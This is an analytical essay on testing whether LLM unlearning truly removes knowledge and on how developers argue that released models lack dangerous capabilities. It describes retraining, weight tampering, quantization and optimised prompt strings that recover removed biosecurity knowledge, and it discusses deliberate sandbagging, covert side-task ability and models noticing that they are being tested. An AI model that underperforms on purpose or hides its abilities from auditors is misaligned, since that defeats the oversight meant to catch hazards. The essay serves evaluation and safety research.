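Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition is met if the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had the organisation started in the other year and the training text reflected that. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Because it concerns the weights, a model can fail it without having any readable feature for the fact.

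Nobody can calculate I for a real language model, so every practical test is indirect. A test that finds the knowledge is much more informative than one that doesn't.

### Scores and written answers

Evaluators usually start with a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP. A score well above guessing shows that the unlearning has failed, but a score near guessing may depend on how the evaluator read the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared two ways of reading them. The first lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The second leaves the options out and compares the average log-probability per token of each answer's text. When they retrained unlearned models, accuracy tended to return to its original level under the first method but often didn't under the second,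 especially after NPO. They recommend reporting results for several formats, because a model that can still give the information in any one of them hasn't unlearned it.

Written answers are closer to real use, but automatic scores for them can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model asked which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the reply's overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the word "English". The opposite error is also possible, as when the diffusion model in Seo and Kim's audit got a low score while returning mostly blanks.

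### Retraining on independent facts

In a relearning test, evaluators briefly retrain the unlearned model and check whether the ability returns. The speed of its return is hard to interpret because evaluators don't know how fast a model that had truly lost the knowledge would learn it again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining leaves out.

One test uses a set of questions whose answers don't imply one another. Researchers apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four-fifths (628), and test it on the rest (157). Learning when Juan Carlos became King of Spain doesn't help a model work out what year Pac-Man came out, so if the knowledge is gone, accuracy on the remaining questions should stay near chance. If accuracy jumps, the retraining has probably undone a general tendency to answer such questions badly.

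Deeb and Roger applied RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent to Llama 3 8B. Their questions covered the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects and WMDP. They cut WMDP to 785 questions by removing close duplicates and questions that test skills. They also limited each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure was

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

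The rate was at least 88% for every method on facts learned in ordinary training. The rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing already earns 25%. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Even so, most of the knowledge had survived. On the dated events, recovery was still large when RMU was made strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

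The results differed for random birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model just before unlearning. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods, not far above chance. Recently taught facts may be easier to remove, so benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, could make a method look better than it is.

In another experiment, the researchers made sure that the knowledge was still in the network after unlearning. They taught the birth years by training only the first half of the network's layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for removal fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the ones to retain was 82%. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted ones to 83%.

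A failure to recover the facts would be weaker evidence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger also note that their test doesn't suit skills such as coding, since practice on some coding problems helps with the rest. This seriously limits the test's use for hazardous abilities, since it requires unrelated facts and the parts of an assembled ability are useful because they work together.

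### Whether a test teaches what it recovers

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test may supply the knowledge it seems to uncover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that predates TOFU's invented authors, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors. Accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other people, even though the model had never learned anything about them. The questions presumably shared patterns that made the right answers easier to guess.

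A prompt can supply information too. One published attack places the same optimised string of 100 tokens before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). Specifying the right option in a four-way question takes 2 bits, so doing this for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold all the answers the attack recovered.

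That doesn't show that the string contains the answers, especially since the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. Feng and colleagues therefore optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised WMDP's biology questions, then gave the string to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Leaked answers could explain the increase, but the string may instead have helped the model handle the format. Format clearly mattered when they applied the attack to an unlearned model, which scored 53.9% when they compared letters but only 26.3% when it wrote its answers.

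Independent held-out facts answer most of this objection, provided that someone checks that they are independent. Deeb and Roger ran their retraining on a model that had never seen the invented birth years, and it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. They couldn't run the same check on facts from ordinary training, because the model already knew them. A model trained on data filtered to exclude those facts could make the check possible. If the same retraining raised accuracy far more in the unlearned model than in the filtered one, the difference would probably come from knowledge that unlearning hadn't removed.

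Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on five examples of text that the model was supposed to retain raised it to 62.4%. This retraining is also unlikely to have taught the model the knowledge it needed, because five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

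### Tampering as a stress test

Prompt-based tests reveal only the worst behaviour that testers can find. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore also altered models' activations and weights, to test the models under harsher conditions than they should ever face in use. They tested 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, produced with eight unlearning methods, against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

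The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, ELM trains a model to erase specified concepts, and TAR is designed to withstand retraining. The last column is a score for long written answers, which reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

| Method | Before attacks | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Written answers (out of 1) |
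|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Tampering restored most of the score after representation rerouting, which would have looked almost perfect if tested with prompts alone. TAR resisted nearly all the retraining, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text, so their low scores are poor evidence of selective removal.

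None of the retraining took more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps. Some of the retraining text came from biology papers, so this experiment distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning new knowledge less cleanly than Deeb and Roger's does. But so few examples are unlikely to have taught the models enough to explain most of the effect.

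Tampering can also help assess a model whose weights outsiders can't change. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining methods recovered at least as much of the unlearned ability as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues then compared the better retraining method with private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, and retraining did at least as well on 60 models. Retraining can therefore give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might elicit, although all 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter original.

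### Compressing the weights

Developers often compress a model before release by rounding its weights. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains how this can undo unlearning. Four-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. The smallest gap between levels in Llama 3.1 8B is about 0.00084, but an unlearning method that spreads its changes across 8 billion weights may change each by only about 0.000002. Most of the changed weights therefore round to the same level as they would have before unlearning.

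Compression has an advantage over retraining as a test because rounding the weights adds no information about the subject. If the score rises afterwards by more than chance would explain, the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights.

Sadhu and colleagues' results are uneven, although they describe the failure of existing methods as systematic. After gradient ascent across the whole network, compressing a Llama model raised its score on WMDP's biology questions from 26.0% to 31.0%. After gradient ascent in three layers, compression raised the score from 54.7% to 57.3%, and after NPO it lowered the score from 44.3% to 42.3%. The paper's introduction gives increases of six to seven points for gradient-based methods in this setting, but its main results show none above five. The largest increase was 13.3 points, from 27.0%, in the cybersecurity accuracy of Qwen-3-8B after SimNPO,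 a variant of NPO. An earlier study that Sadhu and colleagues cite reported recovery of up to 83%.

A score may stay low after compression just because the model is broken. After SimNPO, the Llama model scored 25.0% on biology both before and after compression, but its MMLU score had fallen from 60.3% to 29.5%.

Sadhu and colleagues designed MANSU to survive compression by enlarging small weight changes until the weights round to different levels. It lowered the biology score from 76.3% to 43.0%, and compression lowered it further to 39.0%, while MMLU was 57.3%. This is a much better tradeoff than SimNPO's, but the model still scored well above guessing. Because MANSU was built to pass the compression test, it also needs a different test, such as retraining. The main paper doesn't report retraining results.

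### Traces in the weights

A verifier can also look for traces of the removed knowledge in the weights. ConceptVectors, a benchmark Hong and colleagues developed in 2024, locates parameters associated with particular concepts so that evaluators can check whether unlearning has changed them. Unlike a search of activations, this method could find knowledge the model isn't using at the time.

Sadhu and colleagues propose a related measure, circuit attribution divergence (CAD). They first find the circuit that contributes most to the original model's answers on the unwanted subject, then estimate each connection's contribution before and after unlearning:

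CAD = Σ |s(original) − s(unlearned)| / Σ |s(original)|

Here s is the contribution of one connection, and the sums cover all connections in the original circuit. A value near 0 means the circuit contributes much as before, while a value around 1 means the contributions have changed by about as much as their original size.

A low CAD is a useful warning. LUNAR, a method that steers a model towards replying that it can't answer, lowered the Llama model's biology score to 62.1% but had a CAD of only 0.04. A high CAD is harder to interpret because wide damage to the model can also raise it. MANSU's was 1.14, but SimNPO's was 1.43 because it had damaged the model so widely. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure how much activations change outside the circuit, which was 0.14 for MANSU and 0.87 for SimNPO.

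A high CAD with little change elsewhere doesn't rule out that the model can reach the same answers another way, since circuit studies often find parallel paths. The measure would be more convincing if researchers showed that models with a high CAD regain less of the ability when retrained.

### Four combinations of evidence

An auditor may or may not find a hazard-related feature, and testers may or may not recover the ability. The table gives the closest example of each combination.

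| | Ability recoverable | Ability not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Feature found | Models with clamped features | Models trained without medical text, in part |
| Feature not found | Models treated with RMU | No clear example for an unlearned model |

If the auditor finds a feature and the testers recover the ability, the unlearning has failed. Clamping is a simple example, since anyone who controls the model can remove the clamp. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a broader test that uses SAEs to identify features specific to one class of input, then tries to restore them by steering activations. If this succeeds, it would show that the features had been suppressed rather than deleted, and the test needs no retraining, which might teach the model something.

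A feature can also be present when the ability is missing, as the probe on Rathi and Radford's filtered models suggested. But low scores on medical exams don't prove that an ability can't be recovered, so a complete example would also need a failed attempt to recover it.

The most important case for feature audits is an ability that can be recovered even though its feature is missing, and RMU provides the best example. Li and colleagues reported that a linear probe couldn't recover the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. When Deeb and Roger retrained a Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had treated with RMU and released, most of the lost accuracy returned. RMU scrambles the activations, so a probe on them picks up mostly noise, but the weights can still contain much of the knowledge, and retraining makes it usable again.

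This shows that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. It doesn't show that the ability lacked a dedicated representation, because the knowledge may have had its own features before RMU scrambled them, and those features may return with retraining. The audit fails to detect the ability, which could happen however the model represents it. To learn more, researchers could run a full SAE search before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining, and then suppress any features that had returned.

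The case for removal is strongest when a feature search finds nothing and attempts to recover the ability fail. No study seems to have shown both for an unlearned language model using a thorough feature search. Models trained on filtered data probably meet both conditions, but the evidence for them comes from their training data and their resistance to retraining. A feature search that found nothing would add a little to that evidence, but the failed recovery would still count for more.

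### Derived capabilities and prevented outputs

A test also has to match what the developer meant to remove. *Position* uses the term "derived capability" for a competence that a model gained from certain training data and can apply beyond that data. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, then has to unlearn them. Afterwards, the model may refuse to reproduce the solutions but still be better at solving new problems because it was trained on them.

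To detect this, an evaluator needs new problems of the same kind and a reference model trained without the solutions. The unlearned model should do about as well on the new problems as the reference model. When retraining a reference model costs too much, *Position* recommends using a substitute, such as a checkpoint from before the unwanted data was added, and clearly stating its limits.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing data from suppressing outputs, and argues that neither guarantees the other. A filter can block an answer that the model could still produce, and a model can produce something like the removed data by generalising from what remains. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something recognisable as Mickey Mouse,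 because its training images include people's own photographs of the character.

Unlearning may not make a model safe, since the model can combine innocuous information from its training with whatever a user puts in the prompt. The WMDP benchmark doesn't test this kind of open-ended reasoning. A test of the model alone also can't establish what its outputs would enable, since a harmless detail may be the one thing a particular user was missing. A verifier concerned about misuse therefore has to test the model with the documents and tools that users are likely to have.

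### What a verification report should state

"The developer has unlearned this subject" is too vague for anyone to check. A useful report would state:

- The target: whether the developer aimed to remove the influence of certain data, a set of facts or an ability, and which related knowledge the model should keep.
- The tests: scores in several formats, written answers, tasks that require the ability as well as the facts, and the share of empty or garbled replies. If the developer releases a compressed model, the tests should include that version.
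- The training budget for recovery: the number of examples and steps, the kind of text, how many settings the testers tried, and what the same training did for a reference model. Feng and colleagues also recommend an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may introduce.
- The tools and documents supplied: whether the model could write out its reasoning, search for information, run programs or consult reference texts.
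- The internal evidence: which layers, features and inputs the search covered, what the same search found in the original model, and whether suppressing those features there weakened the ability.

The comparison with the original model is essential for internal evidence. If a search found nothing before unlearning, finding nothing afterwards adds no support.

Suppose a developer tries to remove cheese-making from a model. The report might state that accuracy on cheese-making questions fell from 80% to 27%. After 1,000 steps of retraining on independent facts about cheese, accuracy rose to 33%, while a model trained without any text about cheese reached 31%. With a cheese-making manual in the prompt, the unlearned model reached 75%. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model has lost most of the facts but can still help anyone who has the manual. If a feature for curdling milk was active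 in the original model but no longer responded after unlearning, that would slightly strengthen the first conclusion but wouldn't affect the second.

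## Claims that a released model lacks a capability

Most released models have not gone through unlearning, so their developers can't point to something they removed. They have to judge what many users could do with a model, given whatever documents and tools those users have. Developers publish these judgements in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and in longer risk reports. Some of these judgements claim that a model lacks a capability.

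### How Anthropic argues that Claude falls short

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

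Anthropic claims that Mythos 5.1 lacks a capability only in the case of CB-2. It writes that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", and holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". In the summary, Anthropic states that the model has the CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it says only that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and that it treats the model as having them as a precaution. Someone who read only the summary could think Anthropic had established that the model has these capabilities.

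Mythos 5.1 did well on most of the automated tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221. It also passed Anthropic's first threshold for notable performance on both automated tests for CB-2. None of these scores can support a claim that the model lacks the capability, so that claim depends on what people found when they worked with the model.

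Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Nobody gave it a 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third scored it 0. There were few raters and their experiences of the same model differed widely, so the scores probably reflect each user's skill at getting help as well as the model's ability to give it.

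In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each paired with a language-model expert to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are some evidence against a claim that the model can't replace scarce expertise, although the CB-2 threshold concerns a much rarer kind of specialist.

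Anthropic bases its conclusion on weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted a user's framing even when it was poor, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published studies, and gave overconfident estimates. Better prompting and software reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

Anthropic made a considerable but incomplete effort to elicit the model's best work. Refusals can lower scores, so it used an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards, for the expert studies and some of the automated tests. Participants generally had extended reasoning, web search and research tools. However, Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version, which modestly reduced its confidence in the result. It also says getting the most scientific help out of a model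 is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

Internal features did not affect the decision. Every test that Anthropic lists for these thresholds measures what the model produces or how much it helps people. Anthropic uses internal readouts for a different purpose. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used them in the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, to estimate how often the model treated a behavioural audit as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. A judge found this in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Evaluators can use the readouts to tell when a test may be unreliable, but cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

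### Comparisons, thresholds and daily use

Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly by comparing the two models. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Relying on the comparison is a reasonable way to save effort, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the later one.

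Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of its planning exercises in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in the time allowed without it. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made subtle errors of judgement.

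Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed Anthropic's mind. This is a good objection, because unless a developer says in advance which result would count as reaching a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have contradicted the claim. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR also points out that the decision depended on human-intensive evaluations, which are slow to run and hard for outsiders to repeat.

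Anthropic relies even less on set tests when it judges whether a model can automate AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of its automated tasks, so it didn't run those tasks on Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on its staff's daily use of the model and on internal measures of the pace of research. In daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers, and the internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace that could be attributed to AI.

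The outside evaluator METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. It based this on access to the model through an interface and on some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text. METR has since published a separate assessment based on much more internal information. Mowshowitz reports its estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and disputes the Mythos 5.2 card's decision that the model falls below the threshold. An estimate of 1.9 with that much uncertainty can't establish whether a model is above or below a twofold threshold.

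### When a developer can't rule a capability out

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that include High and Critical. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) said that the company was "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none of them reached High in AI self-improvement. Only the second statement claims that the models lack a level of capability, since the first describes a decision about safeguards. OpenAI had made this difference clear in 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying that the company had no definitive evidence of the ability.

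OpenAI's wording about a later model, Astra, changed as the evidence did. After expert assessments and several days of internal tests, the company announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". By the time it released the model, OpenAI (2026) described Astra as its first to reach the Critical level. "Cannot rule out" therefore means that the developer can't support a claim of absence with the evidence it has at the time, and the model may or may not have the ability.

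OpenAI's Critical threshold also depends on how much human help a model needs. A model reaches it by having either of two abilities, but it must be able to use one without human intervention and the other when given only a high-level goal. A model that needed an expert's help at every stage could fall short of both and still be very useful to that expert.

### The inability argument and its premises

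Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a complete argument for absence would require. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and several British industries already use them. An inability argument, the first of four kinds they describe, holds that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions. It has six premises:

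1. A red team, whose job is to think like an adversary, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
2. The team has designed proxy tasks such that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
5. The system will still be unable to do the tasks if it learns, or if somebody modifies it, while it is in use.
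6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies compared with users and the system itself.

A harmless example illustrates the second premise. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can guide a beginner through making a three-tier wedding cake, and they use a plain sponge as a proxy task. A model that fails at the sponge will probably fail at the wedding cake, but success shows little, because the wedding cake also has to stand up and be ready on the day. Such proxy tasks support a claim that the model lacks an ability only while it fails them. Anthropic describes its automated CB-2 tests as measuring something necessary but insufficient, so once Mythos 5.1 did well on them, Anthropic needed other evidence that the model fell short.

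Even a beginner's failure to bake the sponge is not conclusive, since the beginner could buy one. Failure at a proxy task is strong evidence only if there is good reason to think every route to the harm requires that task. If a model can combine its knowledge in many ways, the red team has to show either that all of them require the proxy skill or that any that don't are too difficult.

The third and fourth premises require more than most system cards provide. Anthropic's account of its biology tests for Mythos 5.1 describes tools, prompts and the helpful-only version, but no fine-tuning on the test tasks. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples, as the best available method for this purpose. If a model still fails after this training, they consider that strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the strategies in the examples.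 That limit matters because a model that assembles an ability from shared parts may be able to assemble it in a way the examples don't include.

They expect the sixth premise to be hard to justify. Users can build a model into other software, known as scaffolding, that breaks up tasks, stores notes and checks results. No red team will find the best scaffolding for every task. A developer could argue that future improvements will be too small to matter, or promise to monitor them and reassess. Under the second option, the claim is valid only for a limited time.

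An inability argument also differs from a control argument, which relies on safeguards to stop a system from causing harm. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards. If a filter stops Fable from answering a biology question, that is evidence for a control argument but not for an inability argument, because a user with access to Mythos might get the answer from the same weights.

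### Whether internal evidence strengthens the argument

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than a model's answers. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and the results depend on which ones the auditors choose. Auditors with full access can also examine activations and fine-tune the weights. The paper's authors write that interpretability tools allow "stronger assurances of what knowledge and capabilities a system has", and that fine-tuning makes it possible to search for dormant harmful abilities. They expect studying a system's internals to help show that it lacks a specific capability, as well as that it has one.

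Clymer and colleagues are more cautious, warning that a system might take a dangerous action without triggering the interpretability tools meant to detect it. When they discuss inability arguments, they cover only tests of dangerous capabilities. They include interpretability among their examples of control and trustworthiness arguments, where it helps show what a system is reasoning about or whether it will behave well. They also list unlearning as an example of a control argument, which makes sense because brief retraining can often reverse its effects.

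The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues compare full access with access to outputs alone, and full access must be at least as good, since an auditor who has it can still run every behavioural test. The warning is about what an auditor can conclude when a tool finds nothing. Finding nothing is evidence that the ability is absent only if the ability would produce an internal sign the tool recognises, and an ability built from shared features may not produce one.

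Casper and colleagues recommend a third kind of evidence that avoids this problem. Auditors with "outside-the-box" access can examine training data, methods and the developer's own test results. A record of data filtering like the one in *Deep Ignorance* could support a claim that a model lacks a capability, but only if the model cannot access the removed documents.

### A blind test of withheld ability

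A model may also fail a test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no instances of sandbagging, but also that the model is among the best it has tested at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than the company believes.

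*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute test of whether auditors could detect withheld ability. One team prepared five models, some of which held back on certain tests. A second team, who weren't told which, tried to identify them with behavioural tests, methods that examine the models' internals, and training. The first team knew which models held back, so the researchers could check the answers.

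The second team couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart. Tests of behaviour alone failed. Linear probes on the models' activations did better, but when used simply, they could be thrown off by other behaviours the first team had trained into the models. Prompting didn't reliably bring out the hidden ability. Fine-tuning did so consistently, and a single correct demonstration was enough to restore full performance.

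Fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, which made it a poor way to identify those that were. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. If training on one demonstration raises the score of a model that was not sandbagging, the first score understated what the model could do with very little further training, and a capability report should include that fact. The Institute therefore recommends that developers train models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging.

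The result favours retraining over internal methods, but only for models that people had deliberately trained to hold back. A model that developed the habit by itself might resist a single demonstration. Fine-tuning of this kind also needs a correct example, which evaluators can easily write for a mathematics problem but may not have for a task that nobody has yet accomplished. A probe doesn't need a solution to the task, which is one reason to keep developing internal methods.

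### One ability in four settings

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can work out how many balls of wool a jumper needs. The pattern requires 1,150 metres of yarn and each ball contains 120 metres. Dividing gives about 9.6, so the knitter needs 10 balls.

First, the auditor gives the model only the names of the pattern and the wool, and asks for a number with no intermediate steps. The model has never seen this pattern, so it can only guess a typical figure. It may get the right answer, 10, by luck, but it will do badly across a range of patterns. On this evidence, the model lacks the ability.

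Next, the auditor lets the model write out its reasoning. The model recalls that a jumper of this size usually takes between 1,000 and 1,300 metres of yarn, and that a ball of this thickness usually contains between 100 and 125 metres. It calculates that the knitter needs between 8 and 13 balls. This estimate would help with a budget but is too imprecise for a shopping list.

In the third setting, the auditor pastes the pattern and the wool label into the prompt. The model finds the two figures, divides one by the other and answers 10. It now has the ability for any pattern that somebody gives it.

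Finally, the auditor gives the model a web browser and a second model to check its work. The knitter now only has to supply the request. The first model finds the pattern, and finds that the manufacturer has reduced the length of yarn in each ball to 105 metres, so the knitter needs 11 balls. The second model confirms that 1,150 metres is the figure for the right size.

The weights are the same in all four settings, but the answer to the auditor's question changes. In the fourth setting, a search engine and a second model do some of the work, and an audit of the first model wouldn't cover them.

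Mythos 5.1's results on one of Anthropic's automated CB-2 tests, black-box RNA sequence modelling and design, depended on the resources it had. In the basic version, it had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In another, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by a different model, and it did better on every measure. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reports and how much from the larger budget.

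### Three statements an auditor might sign

The statement "no feature for the ability was found" describes the result of a search. An auditor who signs it needs to record what the search covered and what the model was doing at the time. The auditor also needs to show how often the method finds features for abilities the model is known to have. Harmless abilities about as rare and complex as the hazardous one would make a fair test.

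The success rate of the search determines how much a reader should learn from an empty result. Let p be the reader's initial probability that the model has the ability and s the chance that the search would find a feature if it did. Assuming that the search never reports a feature when the ability is absent, an empty result changes the probability to

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hazardous ability, and a 60% chance that an audit would find a feature for the ability if the model had it. Finding no feature then lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 29%. The 60% is roughly the share of London boroughs for which the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had features. The chance could be much lower for a hazardous ability, because the model may produce it by combining more general features. If the chance is 10%, finding no feature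 lowers the probability only to 47%.

"No tested method elicited the ability" covers only what the testers tried. To support this statement, an auditor needs to list the model versions, prompts, tools, training methods and people involved, and give evidence that everyone was trying to succeed. The auditor should also show that the same methods work on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as fine-tuning did in the Institute's study. By the same formula, if the methods would elicit the ability 95% of the time when it was present, their failure would reduce a probability of 50% to about 5%. Nobody has measured that rate for the most dangerous abilities.

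The strongest of the three statements is that "the model could not do it within a stated budget". The budget might specify money, time, computing power, training examples, documents, tools and the user's expertise. The statement covers every method within those limits, including ones nobody has tried, so it requires the full argument for inability. The auditor needs proxy tasks that every plausible route depends on, serious fine-tuning, and a red team that can compete with likely users. Testing at several budgets also helps, because if performance is still rising at the largest one, there is little reason to expect failure at a slightly larger one.

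The number of attempts matters as well. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, the number Anthropic ran per model on its RNA test, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. After 100 failures, this upper limit is about 3%. But a user who could make 100 attempts at a 3% success rate, and recognise a success, would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that such a user has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, an auditor would need nearly 6,000 failures in a row. Few evaluators can run that many attempts at a task that takes hours, so most would have to argue from the kinds of mistakes the model makes, as Anthropic does for CB-2.

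Anthropic's CB-2 claim comes closest to the third statement, because it concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model. But Anthropic gives no figure for the team's resources, and its evidence comes from particular people using particular model versions and tools. That evidence supports the second statement well. To support the third, Anthropic would need to specify the budget, fine-tune the model on suitable tasks, and say how soon improvements in scaffolding would make retesting necessary.
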